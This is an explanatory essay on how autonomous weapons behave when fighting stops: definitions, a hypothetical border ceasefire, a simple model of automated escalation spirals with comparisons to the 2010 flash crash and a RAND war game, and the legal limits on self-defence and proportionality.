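# How autonomous weapons can be designed to stand down after a ceasefire, a withdrawal or a change in an opponent's conduct

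## What changes for an autonomous weapon when the fighting stops

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares what the sensors pick up (heat, shape, speed, a radar signal) with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires when the two match. People write that description, choose the area and switch the weapon on. After that, the conditions for an attack stay the same until someone changes them or the weapon runs out of time, fuel or ammunition.

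A soldier who hears over the radio that a ceasefire starts at 18:00 can hold fire with an enemy tank in plain view. An autonomous weapon that fires on tanks cannot detect the ceasefire with its cameras or radar, because the tank has the same outline and engine heat at 18:01 as it had at 17:59.

The same thing can happen at sea. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Steven Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve captain, imagines a naval blockade in which the defender's autonomous weapons engage any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. Sacks finds the arrangement most stable when the weapons work predictably and the opponent knows it. If the two sides then agreed a truce and a relief ship came within that distance, it would still meet the condition for firing, because a threat that works by leaving no room for appeal is also hard to call off.

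### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Two definitions of autonomous weapons appear often, and their core wording is nearly identical. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, defines them as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

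The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones, whereas the US directive does not apply to mines or to cyber capabilities (see the annotated text in Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. Both definitions leave out a weapon that only homes in on a target a person has already picked, which the DoD calls semi-autonomous. Under the DoD's definition, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection, so a drone sent out to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

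In a ceasefire, the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters less than how long a weapon keeps running after the last human input and whether a message can reach it in that time. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous under the directive, yet their operators cannot call them back. The main kinds of weapon differ a great deal in how long they run and whether they can receive a message.

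- **Close-in air defences** are fast-firing guns or interceptors that destroy missiles and shells just before impact. They react to incoming munitions, so a real halt in fighting mostly silences them. A person usually watches them and can suspend an attack.
- **Counter-fire systems** track a shell in flight, calculate where it came from and pass the position to a battery that fires back. A person normally gives the order to fire, but that step is easy to automate. One stray round after a ceasefire would then be enough to set the battery off.
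- **Sentry guns** cover a fixed strip of ground, such as a border, with cameras and heat sensors. A villager walking home after a truce may look much like an infiltrator.
- **Loitering munitions** are drones with a built-in warhead that circle over an area until a target appears. Some have no radio contact with anyone.
- **Mines** can wait for decades, and most have no receiver at all.
- **Automated cyber defence** is software that blocks an intrusion or, in more aggressive designs, disables the computers from which it seems to come. Malicious code that one side planted during the war may go on running after the ceasefire and provoke a response.

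Several of these weapons perform automated self-defence, which means they fire on what their software classifies as an actual or imminent attack, without a new human decision.

### Human approval and human supervision

A weapon under human approval fires only after a person agrees to that particular attack, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". A weapon under human supervision fires on its own while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The US Department of Defense treats a supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon and requires that its operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

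If the link breaks or the operator looks away, a weapon that needs approval to attack does nothing, while a weapon that is only supervised goes on firing. Officers can carry out a ceasefire with the first kind by no longer approving attacks. With the second kind, somebody has to intervene in time, over a working connection.

Human supervision is already normal for the autonomous weapons that armed forces have used longest. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and their usual targets are missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC also warns that armed forces are loosening these limits. Scharre points to one example in the 2023 directive, which drops a condition from the 2012 version. Under the 2012 version, supervised defensive weapons could skip a special senior review only if they stood alongside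 the people they protected, who could walk over and shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

American doctrine may move further from human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, however, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive itself is also due for replacement. In June 2026 the White House announced, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that the Secretary of War must issue an updated version. Bloomberg reported a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen around September, but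 no new text appears to be public.

Russia and Ukraine also describe human control differently. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, explains in Salon that Ukrainian defence ministry rules call for a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Russian officials stress the ability to alter a weapon, deactivate it or restrict its targets, but do not insist that a person confirm each target. The Russian position is closer to supervision than to the form of approval in Ukraine's rules, and it depends on a command reaching the weapon.

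### What is in use in 2026

Most of the autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine is fairly limited. In November 2025, as McAuliffe recounts in Salon, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its pilot and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. The pilot had chosen the target, and software flew the last stretch. One Ukrainian module takes over for the final 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A drone with that module would be flying itself at the start of a ceasefire only if it was already in those last 18 seconds. Nobody has reliable numbers for such drones, though they seem to make up a small share of the millions the two armies have launched.

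Russia reportedly fielded the V2U drone in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered examples found a small Nvidia computer designed to run AI software. Examples from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator in control. McAuliffe takes this to mean that the drone can select and attack targets by itself after launch. This physical evidence is stronger than marketing claims, but it comes from one of the warring parties, and it concerns what the drone can do and doesn't establish who chose the target in a given strike. The missing radio matters most here because no one can send such a drone a stop order, meaning an authenticated command to cease attacks, return or deactivate.

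Evidence for the reported swarm test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, is weaker. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that came down on a field there two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The separate claim that AI identified the targets rests largely on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in the technology, who said of the chosen area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". McAuliffe, in Salon, mentions reports that the drones had been preprogrammed, in which case they may not have selected any targets.

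Similar caution applies to other accounts. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, without a radio link, in strikes on occupied Crimea. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. The company behind the 500-metre module advertises fully autonomous versions, but this does not establish that anyone has used them in combat. In the Russian strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, operators chose the station and software chose the aim point, which is more autonomy than simple final guidance but less than in the other cases.

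### Five ways in which fighting can stop

"The fighting has stopped" can describe several different events. Sensors can detect signs of some of them, while others exist mainly in documents or in a commander's mind.

| Event | What it means | What sensors might pick up | What someone must tell the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | An agreed or declared halt to fighting, which may be temporary, partial or limited to an area | Fewer launches and explosions, but only after it has begun | The start time, the area and any exceptions |
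| Armistice | A formal agreement between the warring parties to suspend military operations, often with no end date and without a peace treaty | Over days or weeks, troops leaving a buffer zone | The dividing line, the zone and the conduct that the terms allow |
| Withdrawal | The movement of forces away from contact; it is not surrender and does not by itself protect them from attack | Vehicles or troops moving away | Whether the movement is part of an agreement |
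| Surrender | Fighters stop resisting and submit to the opponent's power | Sometimes a white flag, raised hands or abandoned weapons | Any surrender that commanders have arranged by radio or in talks |
| Unilateral pause | One side stops attacking without any agreement | An absence of attacks | Whether the pause is deliberate, and how long it should last |

An autonomous weapon can easily act on a ceasefire once the message arrives, but it can detect almost no sign of one before then. In a withdrawal, radar can measure a column's direction and speed quite well, but a column that appears to be retreating may be going home or driving round to attack from the flank. Quiet is the most ambiguous sign, because a battery that has stopped firing may be observing a truce or waiting for shells, or it may have been destroyed.

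Surrender is the change most likely to be visible to the weapon, at least when a person makes the gesture in front of a working camera. The crew of a distant gun would probably find it much harder to surrender to a drone that recognises only the gun.

Some of the information the weapon needs is easy to supply in advance. The Korean armistice of 1953 took effect twelve hours after it was signed, which gave commanders time to pass the word. A similar interval could be used to load the start time into software with an accurate clock. In a partial ceasefire, the weapon also needs reliable data on its own position and on the boundary of the area where fighting has stopped. A unilateral pause may have no announced time or boundary to load.

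### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

An autonomous weapon that does not stand down when the fighting stops can restart it. Writers on strategy classify such escalation by what people intended. Sacks defines accidental escalation as the unintended result of unintended events. A software fault that launches a drone during a truce is an example. Inadvertent escalation starts with an intended act that crosses a threshold the actor did not realize mattered to the opponent. For example, a commander might keep loitering munitions circling after a ceasefire as a precaution, and the other side might read them as preparation for an attack. In deliberate escalation, the actor takes a step because they know it will raise the level of violence.

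People in the opposing headquarters cannot tell which of these they are looking at, because their radar shows only an armed drone coming towards them.

### The border example

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties. Two states, North and South, share a 40-kilometre border. Each has one counter-fire battery and 20 armed drones. A ceasefire starts at 18:00.

At 17:50, while the war is still on, South launches a drone that has no radio link and enough power to fly for 30 minutes. Its software searches for targets without further human input. The drone is still flying at 18:00, with 20 minutes of power left, and it crosses into North's territory at 18:10.

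All of this can happen even if the drone works properly. The US directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and Scharre reads this as a ban on fielding weapons without such bounds. A half-hour limit is a bound, but it still lets the drone search for targets for 20 minutes after the ceasefire begins. If South's officers knew of the 18:00 start before they launched, they could have set an earlier cut-off. If the news reached them at 17:55, they had no way to pass it on to the drone. Lawyers also disagree about when such an attack begins; the ICRC holds that it begins at activation, here 17:50.

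North's operators see an armed drone cross the border ten minutes into a ceasefire, and they cannot tell whether it is late, faulty or the first of many. They could shoot it down, fire on the place it came from, or send their own drones across. North's response rule sets whether, when and how strongly a system answers an attack. If that rule treats any incoming drone as an attack on the whole border, the machines could do all three before anyone telephones South.

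South's battery may then detect North's shells at, say, 18:12. South has received nothing from its drone since launch, so its counter-fire radar data would show an unprovoked breach by North. North's data would show an earlier breach by South, and both records would be accurate but incomplete.

What should the drone do at 18:00, and at the border if it is still in the air? Should North's defences destroy it and take no further action? Should either battery fire without a person's approval? Should the other 39 drones stay on the ground? If the drone comes down at 18:20 without hitting anything, how long should North's machines keep treating South as an attacker?

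## How automated self-defence can become an escalation spiral

In the border example, North's shells look to South like an unprovoked attack. If South's battery then fires back without waiting for a person to approve it, North's radar detects an attack too. The two sides are now shelling each other, although nobody has decided to end the ceasefire.

An escalation spiral is a series of exchanges in which each response is stronger than the last. Automated self-defence can produce one, depending on how strongly each system responds to what it detects. How far it escalates depends largely on how soon a person can intervene.

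### The loop, step by step

Each turn of the exchange goes through the same steps:

1. A sensor detects an event, such as an object rising quickly from the other side of the border.
2. Software classifies the event as an attack or as something harmless, and estimates its size.
3. The system fires or holds its fire, according to its response rule.
4. The shells or drones arrive on the other side. The opponent's sensors detect them as an event, and the steps start again there.

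An escalation spiral can start without a real attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) give the examples of a glint of sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame, an unexpected move by the opponent, and a malfunction. But the response to a false alarm is a real attack, so the exchange can continue even if the sensors on both sides work perfectly from then on.

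Automated counter-fire can feed an escalation spiral because it lands on the opponent's territory, giving the opponent a new event to detect and respond to. A gun that shoots down a shell over its own base does not have this effect, since it sends nothing to the other side. Altmann and Sauer point out that some advanced defensive systems can already target the source of incoming fire automatically, which blurs the line between defence and offence.

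### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

In a simple model of this loop, the force of an attack is a single number, such as the number of shells in a volley, and each side's response equals the attack it perceives times a fixed factor. If North's factor is *a* and South's is *b*, one response from each side multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if that product is above 1, dies out if it is below 1, and continues at the same strength if it is exactly 1.

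Restraint on one side may not be enough, because the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' response ratios. If North answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and South with 0.8 times, the product is 1.2, and the force grows by a fifth each round even though South always sends back less than it received. For the exchange to die out by itself, South would have to answer with less than two-thirds of the force it receives.

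Something similar happened on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million, as Altmann and Sauer recount. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. Each round of repricing therefore raised the prices by about 27%, even though one seller was always trying to be slightly cheaper. No one bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

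The table below applies the model to the border example. The figures are illustrative. They assume that North's first volley is ten shells and that each battery then responds five times.

| Factor on both sides | Error in measuring the incoming attack | Effective factor | Force of the tenth response, compared with the first volley | Shells in the tenth response | Shells fired in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
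| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 6.2 times | 62 | 322 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.8 | 0.11 times | 1 | 46 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.9 | 0.35 times | 3 or 4 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 25% too high | 1.125 | 3.2 times | 32 | 212 |

In the last row, officers on both sides have set their batteries to return 10% less fire than they receive, which is supposed to calm the exchange. But each battery overestimates the incoming attack by 25%, perhaps because its radar counts some shells twice. The effective factor is therefore 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, and the exchange more than triples in force. An overestimate of just over 11% would be enough to raise a factor of 0.9 above 1. Officers who expect errors of 25% would have to set the factor below 0.8.

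An exchange that dies out can still do a lot of damage. At 0.8, the batteries fire 46 shells during a ceasefire, more than four times as many as in the first volley.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, described arms races in much the same way in the 1930s. In his equations, *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

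d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. *a* and *b* (not the same as the factors above) measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains each state, and *g* and *h* represent grievances that persist whatever the other side does. The race escalates without limit if *kl* is greater than *ab* and settles at a steady level if it is smaller. The ratios *k*/*a* and *l*/*b* correspond to the two response factors, and their product must stay below 1 for the race to settle.

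The US Office of Technology Assessment used the same idea in a 1985 definition that Altmann and Sauer quote. The office called a deployment potentially destabilising if it was likely to prompt a response that would lead the first side to raise its level of deployment further.

The grievance terms in an arms race have a counterpart on the border, although exchanges of fire take minutes rather than years. Suppose each battery answers with 0.8 shells for every shell it receives, then adds two shells to every volley because somebody wanted each response to be noticeable. A volley of ten shells now brings a reply of 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 shells. The product of the two factors is 0.64, well below 1, but the firing continues at the same strength until a battery runs out of shells or a person stops it.

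### The time a commander needs

If each response takes 30 seconds, the ten responses in the table take five minutes. If North's first shells arrive at 18:12, the tenth response comes at 18:17, three minutes before the drone that started the exchange runs out of power.

Five minutes might be enough for one decision. Altmann and Sauer allow up to a few seconds for communication delays and a few minutes for people to deliberate. Suppose a commander needs three minutes to learn what has happened, doubt it, check it and give an order. By then there have been six responses, and with both factors at 1.2 the force has tripled. If each move took five seconds, as it might in a cyber exchange, there would be 36 responses in the same three minutes, and the force would in theory reach about 700 times its starting level.

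In this model, therefore, only the factors determine whether an exchange grows, while speed determines how large it has become when somebody intervenes.

One commander can end the spiral by holding fire for a turn. The battery's factor for that turn is zero, so the product is zero too. But the commander has to leave the last volley unanswered, quite possibly while casualty reports are coming in.

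The model leaves out the steps and ceilings in real response rules, and the changes officers make to those rules as a crisis develops. It also measures all force on one scale, although a government may respond calmly to the loss of ten drones and go to war over the loss of one crew.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known example of automated systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value within minutes and regained most of it the same afternoon.

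In a joint report, US market regulators traced much of the fall to a program that a large investor was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index. The program sold at a pace equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. US prosecutors later said that a London trader's fake orders had also contributed to the fall.

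Writers on military AI took up the comparison, and "flash war" became a common name for what they feared. *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists flash wars among the new risks that this literature predicts, along with inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous weapons.

The comparison works well in one respect. The selling program did what its owner set it to do, and so, as far as anyone knows, did most of the traders' software. The trouble came from how the programs interacted, which no one had tested because no one owned them all. Two armies' defences are also untested together because no one owns both, and each army tries to keep its software secret from the other.

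In other respects, war is more dangerous. Markets have an authority above the traders that can halt trading, and Altmann and Sauer stress that international politics has nothing like it. North and South would have to agree in advance on their own version of a trading halt. Deaths also can't be undone, whereas exchanges were able to cancel thousands of trades after the flash crash.

But physical limits slow the spiral and shorten it. An artillery shell takes around half a minute to reach a target ten kilometres away, so an exchange of shells at that range could hardly go faster than 30 seconds a move. Weapons also run out. If North and South answered each drone with two, they would use up all 40 of their drones by the sixth launch.

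These limits are weakest in cyber conflict, where an attack can arrive almost at once and software costs nothing to copy. They were much stronger in the Cold War. According to Altmann and Sauer, both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack several times, including one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and another by training tapes accidentally loaded into a warning system. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to check again and find the mistake.

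### RAND's war game

The flash crash involved real machines but no weapons, so writers looking for evidence about weapons often turn to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by RAND, an American research institute that does a lot of work for the US government. RAND's researchers ran a war game in which human players directed forces with large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published a move-by-move account of the game later that year.

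The scenario was a future crisis in East Asia that set China against the United States and Japan. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system, but still had crews aboard many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people but relied heavily on unmanned craft.

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched the exercises but did not respond.

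Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was baffled, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations, during which an unmanned Japanese cargo ship was lost. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which retreated out of range with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered striking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

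RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, though, the main turning points look slower than those of a flash war and more dependent on human decisions. China's side may have seen attacking unmanned targets as low-risk because no one would die. The allies chose to respond to the loss of those targets by killing a crew. The game therefore seems to be better evidence that people using autonomous systems can misjudge each other than that two machines can get caught in a loop.

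RAND also observed that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, so switching a defence to automatic can itself look like a threat. The report concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a destroyer may turn back as a concession that an opponent's software cannot recognise.

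A single game cannot show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship, and there was no second run with ordinary weapons for comparison, whereas researchers can repeat games between language models hundreds of times. Yuna Huh Wong, the report's first author, describes a more modest purpose for games in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), saying that a good one raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights the participants had not thought of. By that standard, the single-destroyer blockade was useful because it showed how people could see no meaning in a move that was logical for the other side's AI.

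### Why some writers expect flash wars

Altmann and Sauer, who make the fullest case for worry, imagine a political crisis in which two sides have deployed swarms (large groups of cooperating drones) close to each other. Each swarm could destroy the other in an instant, so its software would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second, and might counter-attack to avoid losing the swarm. Neither side could test beforehand how the swarms would interact. An army that put people back into the process to double-check would react more slowly than its opponent, so both sides would have a reason to leave them out.

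The last step is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it explains why careful governments might still build weapons they consider dangerous. Altmann and Sauer are less convincing when they call the outcome of an encounter between swarms clearly unpredictable, since their evidence comes mostly from markets and Cold War warning systems. They also do not expect this kind of escalation if only one side has autonomous weapons. In the border example, if South's officers took ten minutes over every response, North's officers would have ten minutes as well.

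Scharre has a similar worry, based on a simpler argument. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), cites his argument that countries which normally avoid autonomous weapons are more likely to deploy them in a crisis, to keep their own soldiers out of danger. The weapon could then attack a legitimate target when its operators did not want an attack. Scharre adds that this could happen even with a robot that only shoots in self-defence, and that any deaths could make tensions hard to reduce. His argument doesn't depend on a swarm or a second machine, so it is easier to apply to present-day weapons. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that swarming warfare will probably come over the next several decades.

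Leys begins with a case in which a person stopped an escalation. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, and the temperature on board had reached 45°C. They believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had permission to use them, but its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe they were under attack and refused his consent, which under Soviet rules was enough to prevent a launch.

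Leys asks what would have happened if a computer chip had made the decision on B-59. The incident also offers an argument for automation, because fear and exhaustion had helped bring the crew close to firing, and a machine has neither. Leys argues that "with the right rules" autonomous weapons may prevent unintended escalation in a crisis. He suggests that legal advice could keep armed forces from activating a weapon whose first strike would be unlawful, and that developers may eventually be able to program the legal test into the weapon itself. The second suggestion depends on software that can recognise an imminent attack, and B-59's officers disagreed about whether they faced one.

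### The sceptics' case

Losing a drone may provoke a government less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leys mentions another case from January 2020, when Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq without killing anyone and the United States did not respond in kind. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND also judged after its war game that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. RAND considered the opposite combination, in which machines decide and people are in the line of fire, the most dangerous.

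The same indifference to losing machines can make attacks more tempting. In the war game, China's moves against unmanned ships and aircraft seemed to carry little risk until the allies responded. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned weapons have already made governments readier to use force, because fewer of their own soldiers are in danger. So drones may lower the response factor but increase the number of first attacks, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

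Another sceptical argument is that a machine can wait before firing because it has no life to protect. A frightened sentry may shoot first, but an officer can set a drone to wait for a second or third sign of an attack, and if the officer is wrong, the army loses only a drone. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that supporters of autonomous weapons make this argument, but their own swarm scenario suggests that it fails when losing the swarm would mean losing the battle. The machines' owners may not let them wait then, or when they are guarding a ship full of sailors.

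Automation can also give leaders more time to decide. If interceptors stop most of an incoming volley, leaders have fewer casualties to avenge and less reason to fire back at once. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers escalation less of a concern with air defences, apart from the danger of misidentifying a civilian aircraft. This strongly supports automated interception, but it doesn't support automated counter-fire. If North's guns destroyed the late drone and its battery did not fire, South would have no shells to detect at 18:12.

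Most current military AI is also some way from the closed loop of a flash war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces in the war on Iran used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and plan strikes. These uses prepare for attacks and do not involve automatic return fire. However, the article predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work that includes offensive cyber operations, where the delays between moves are shortest.

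*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) raises the possibility that the danger will change as armed forces get used to the technology. An army can learn a great deal about its own systems in exercises, but it has far fewer chances to learn how they behave against an opponent's systems, because the opponent will not make those available for testing.

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), a more recent RAND work by Zachary Burdette and three colleagues, considers six routes from AI to war and concludes that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the risk further. Two of the routes are closer to the border example: unintended military action through accidents or loss of control,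 and bad or very hawkish advice from AI to leaders. The other four are shifts in power, fear of such shifts, cheaper aggression and social upheaval.

This does not contradict the 2020 report, which was about how autonomous systems could cause escalation, not how often they would start a major war. The finding is also less reassuring for a ceasefire. Leaders can only manage a crisis if they hear about it in time, and the first five minutes on the border might pass before they do. North and South were also at war until 18:00, so a few volleys could restart the fighting without anyone having to start a new war.

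## When the legal right to use force ends

Until 18:00, North's gunners may attack South's soldiers and weapons because the two states are at war. After 18:00 they need another legal basis, which will usually be self-defence. A state at war can keep attacking until the war ends or is suspended, but a right of self-defence lasts only as long as the threat. Engineers who write the rules for an automated battery therefore need to know which right would justify each shot.

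One body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. Another, international humanitarian law, governs how people fight once a conflict exists. RULAC's *Use of force*, part of an online guide to the law of armed conflict, explains that humanitarian law applies regardless of who had the right to fight. An army that is lawfully defending its country can therefore still break humanitarian law in the way it attacks a village.

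### Three rules called "proportionality"

Lawyers use "proportionality" for three different limits on force, so an instruction to "respond proportionately" is of little use to a programmer until someone says which limit they mean.

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force without the Security Council's authorisation only in self-defence, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. On the usual view, the state may use the force it needs to stop and repel the attack. Leys instead uses a measure from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, which compares the force, casualties and damage on each side. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a bombardment has killed two people and the only way to stop it is to destroy a battery with a crew of 30. A government could justify the strike as necessary, but would find it harder to justify by comparing the deaths on each side.

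The rule for military units comes from rules of engagement, the orders that set when armed forces may fire. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of a US military handbook for lawyers, reprints the unclassified core of the 2005 American Standing Rules of Engagement. Under these rules, a unit should use enough force to "respond decisively". This may be more force than the attacker used, as long as the nature, duration and scope of the response do not exceed what the unit needs. The American rules therefore allow a response factor above 1 in the border model.

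Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The deaths of enemy soldiers do not count towards this harm, and the rule applies regardless of who fired first.

| | A state's self-defence | A unit's self-defence (US rules) | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
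| Limit | The force the state needs to repel the attack | The force the unit needs to respond decisively | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
| Who judges | The government, and afterwards other states and sometimes the International Court of Justice | The commander or soldier on the spot | Whoever plans, orders or carries out the attack |
| When | Before using force, and again in hindsight | From the first sign of an attack until the threat ends | Before the attack, with a duty to call it off if circumstances change |
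| What a machine would need to know | Whether a state has launched an armed attack, and what it would take to stop it | Whether this object is attacking or about to attack, and whether it has stopped | What the target is, which civilians are nearby, and how much its destruction would help at that moment |

Suppose South fires one shell after the ceasefire, hitting nobody, and North replies with ten, killing eight of South's gunners and no civilians. North has not broken the civilian rule. Whether it has broken the unit rule depends on whether South's battery was going to fire again and whether fewer shells would have stopped it. At the level of states, lawyers would first argue over whether one shell was an armed attack, and then whether to weigh South's eight deaths against North's none.

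### Hostile acts, hostile intent and declared hostile forces

Under the American rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that those forces have orders to protect. Force that directly impedes their mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units against either.

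A lot depends on how "imminent" is defined. Leys uses a strict standard for states, taken from an 1842 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". American units have a looser standard, under which imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous" and people at any level may make the assessment from the facts they have at the time. A programmer would have to replace that assessment with a measurable threshold, such as a distance or a time to impact, and whoever chose the threshold would be making much of the legal judgment.

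According to the handbook, US forces should warn an opponent when time and circumstances permit, and give it the chance to withdraw or stop, but they are not required to de-escalate. Warnings also help soldiers find out what someone intends. At checkpoints, they have used signs, loudspeakers, barriers and laser pointers partly to see how an approaching driver reacts. This would not work on South's drone because it has no radio, so North's operators could not infer South's intentions from the drone's failure to turn back.

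The rules also allow a unit to pursue and attack a force that has committed a hostile act, but only if that force continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. Punishing a force that has broken off its attack and no longer poses a threat is not self-defence under this text.

Once the appropriate US authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack it without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. The handbook describes this as a shift in the basis for attack from conduct to status. Units still may not attack people who are surrendering or who are out of action because of wounds or sickness.

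### Why one permission lapses and the other lasts

A gunman fires at an American patrol, slings his rifle over his shoulder and walks away. If the patrol's only reason for shooting him is his conduct, its permission ends when he stops being a threat, because the rules of engagement authorise self-defence only while the hostile act or intent continues. If he belongs to a declared hostile force, the patrol can shoot him as he walks away or the next morning, even if he poses no threat at the time. The public text of the rules sets no expiry date for such a declaration, so it presumably lasts until someone with the authority revokes it.

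Software that relies on conduct has to check it again before every shot, whereas software that relies on status uses a database entry that stays the same until somebody changes it. Printed rules can go out of date in the same way. American soldiers carry cards that summarise the rules of engagement, and when the rules change, the handbook suggests printing new cards in another colour and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. A drone without a radio can't be updated once it is in the air.

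Conduct-based permission can also last too long in practice. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, the US Army lawyer Gary Corn (2016) argues that the Standing Rules mistakenly base the self-defence of small units on the law of national self-defence. As the US government broadened its idea of when a nation may strike first, the authority of small units grew too. Corn argues that this helped blur the line in Iraq and Afghanistan between responding to people's conduct and targeting them by status. An officer with a broad idea of hostile intent could justify shooting the departing gunman by saying he might come back.

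Corn also argues that soldiers use force as agents of the state, not under a personal right of self-preservation that overrides their commanders' restrictions. His argument is about people, but it seems even stronger for machines. A government that doesn't let an unattended battery fire in its own defense takes no right away from anyone, although the same restriction could endanger any soldiers stationed next to the battery.

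### Retreat, surrender and incapacity

During a war, soldiers are generally lawful targets whatever they are doing. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects three groups from attack: people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

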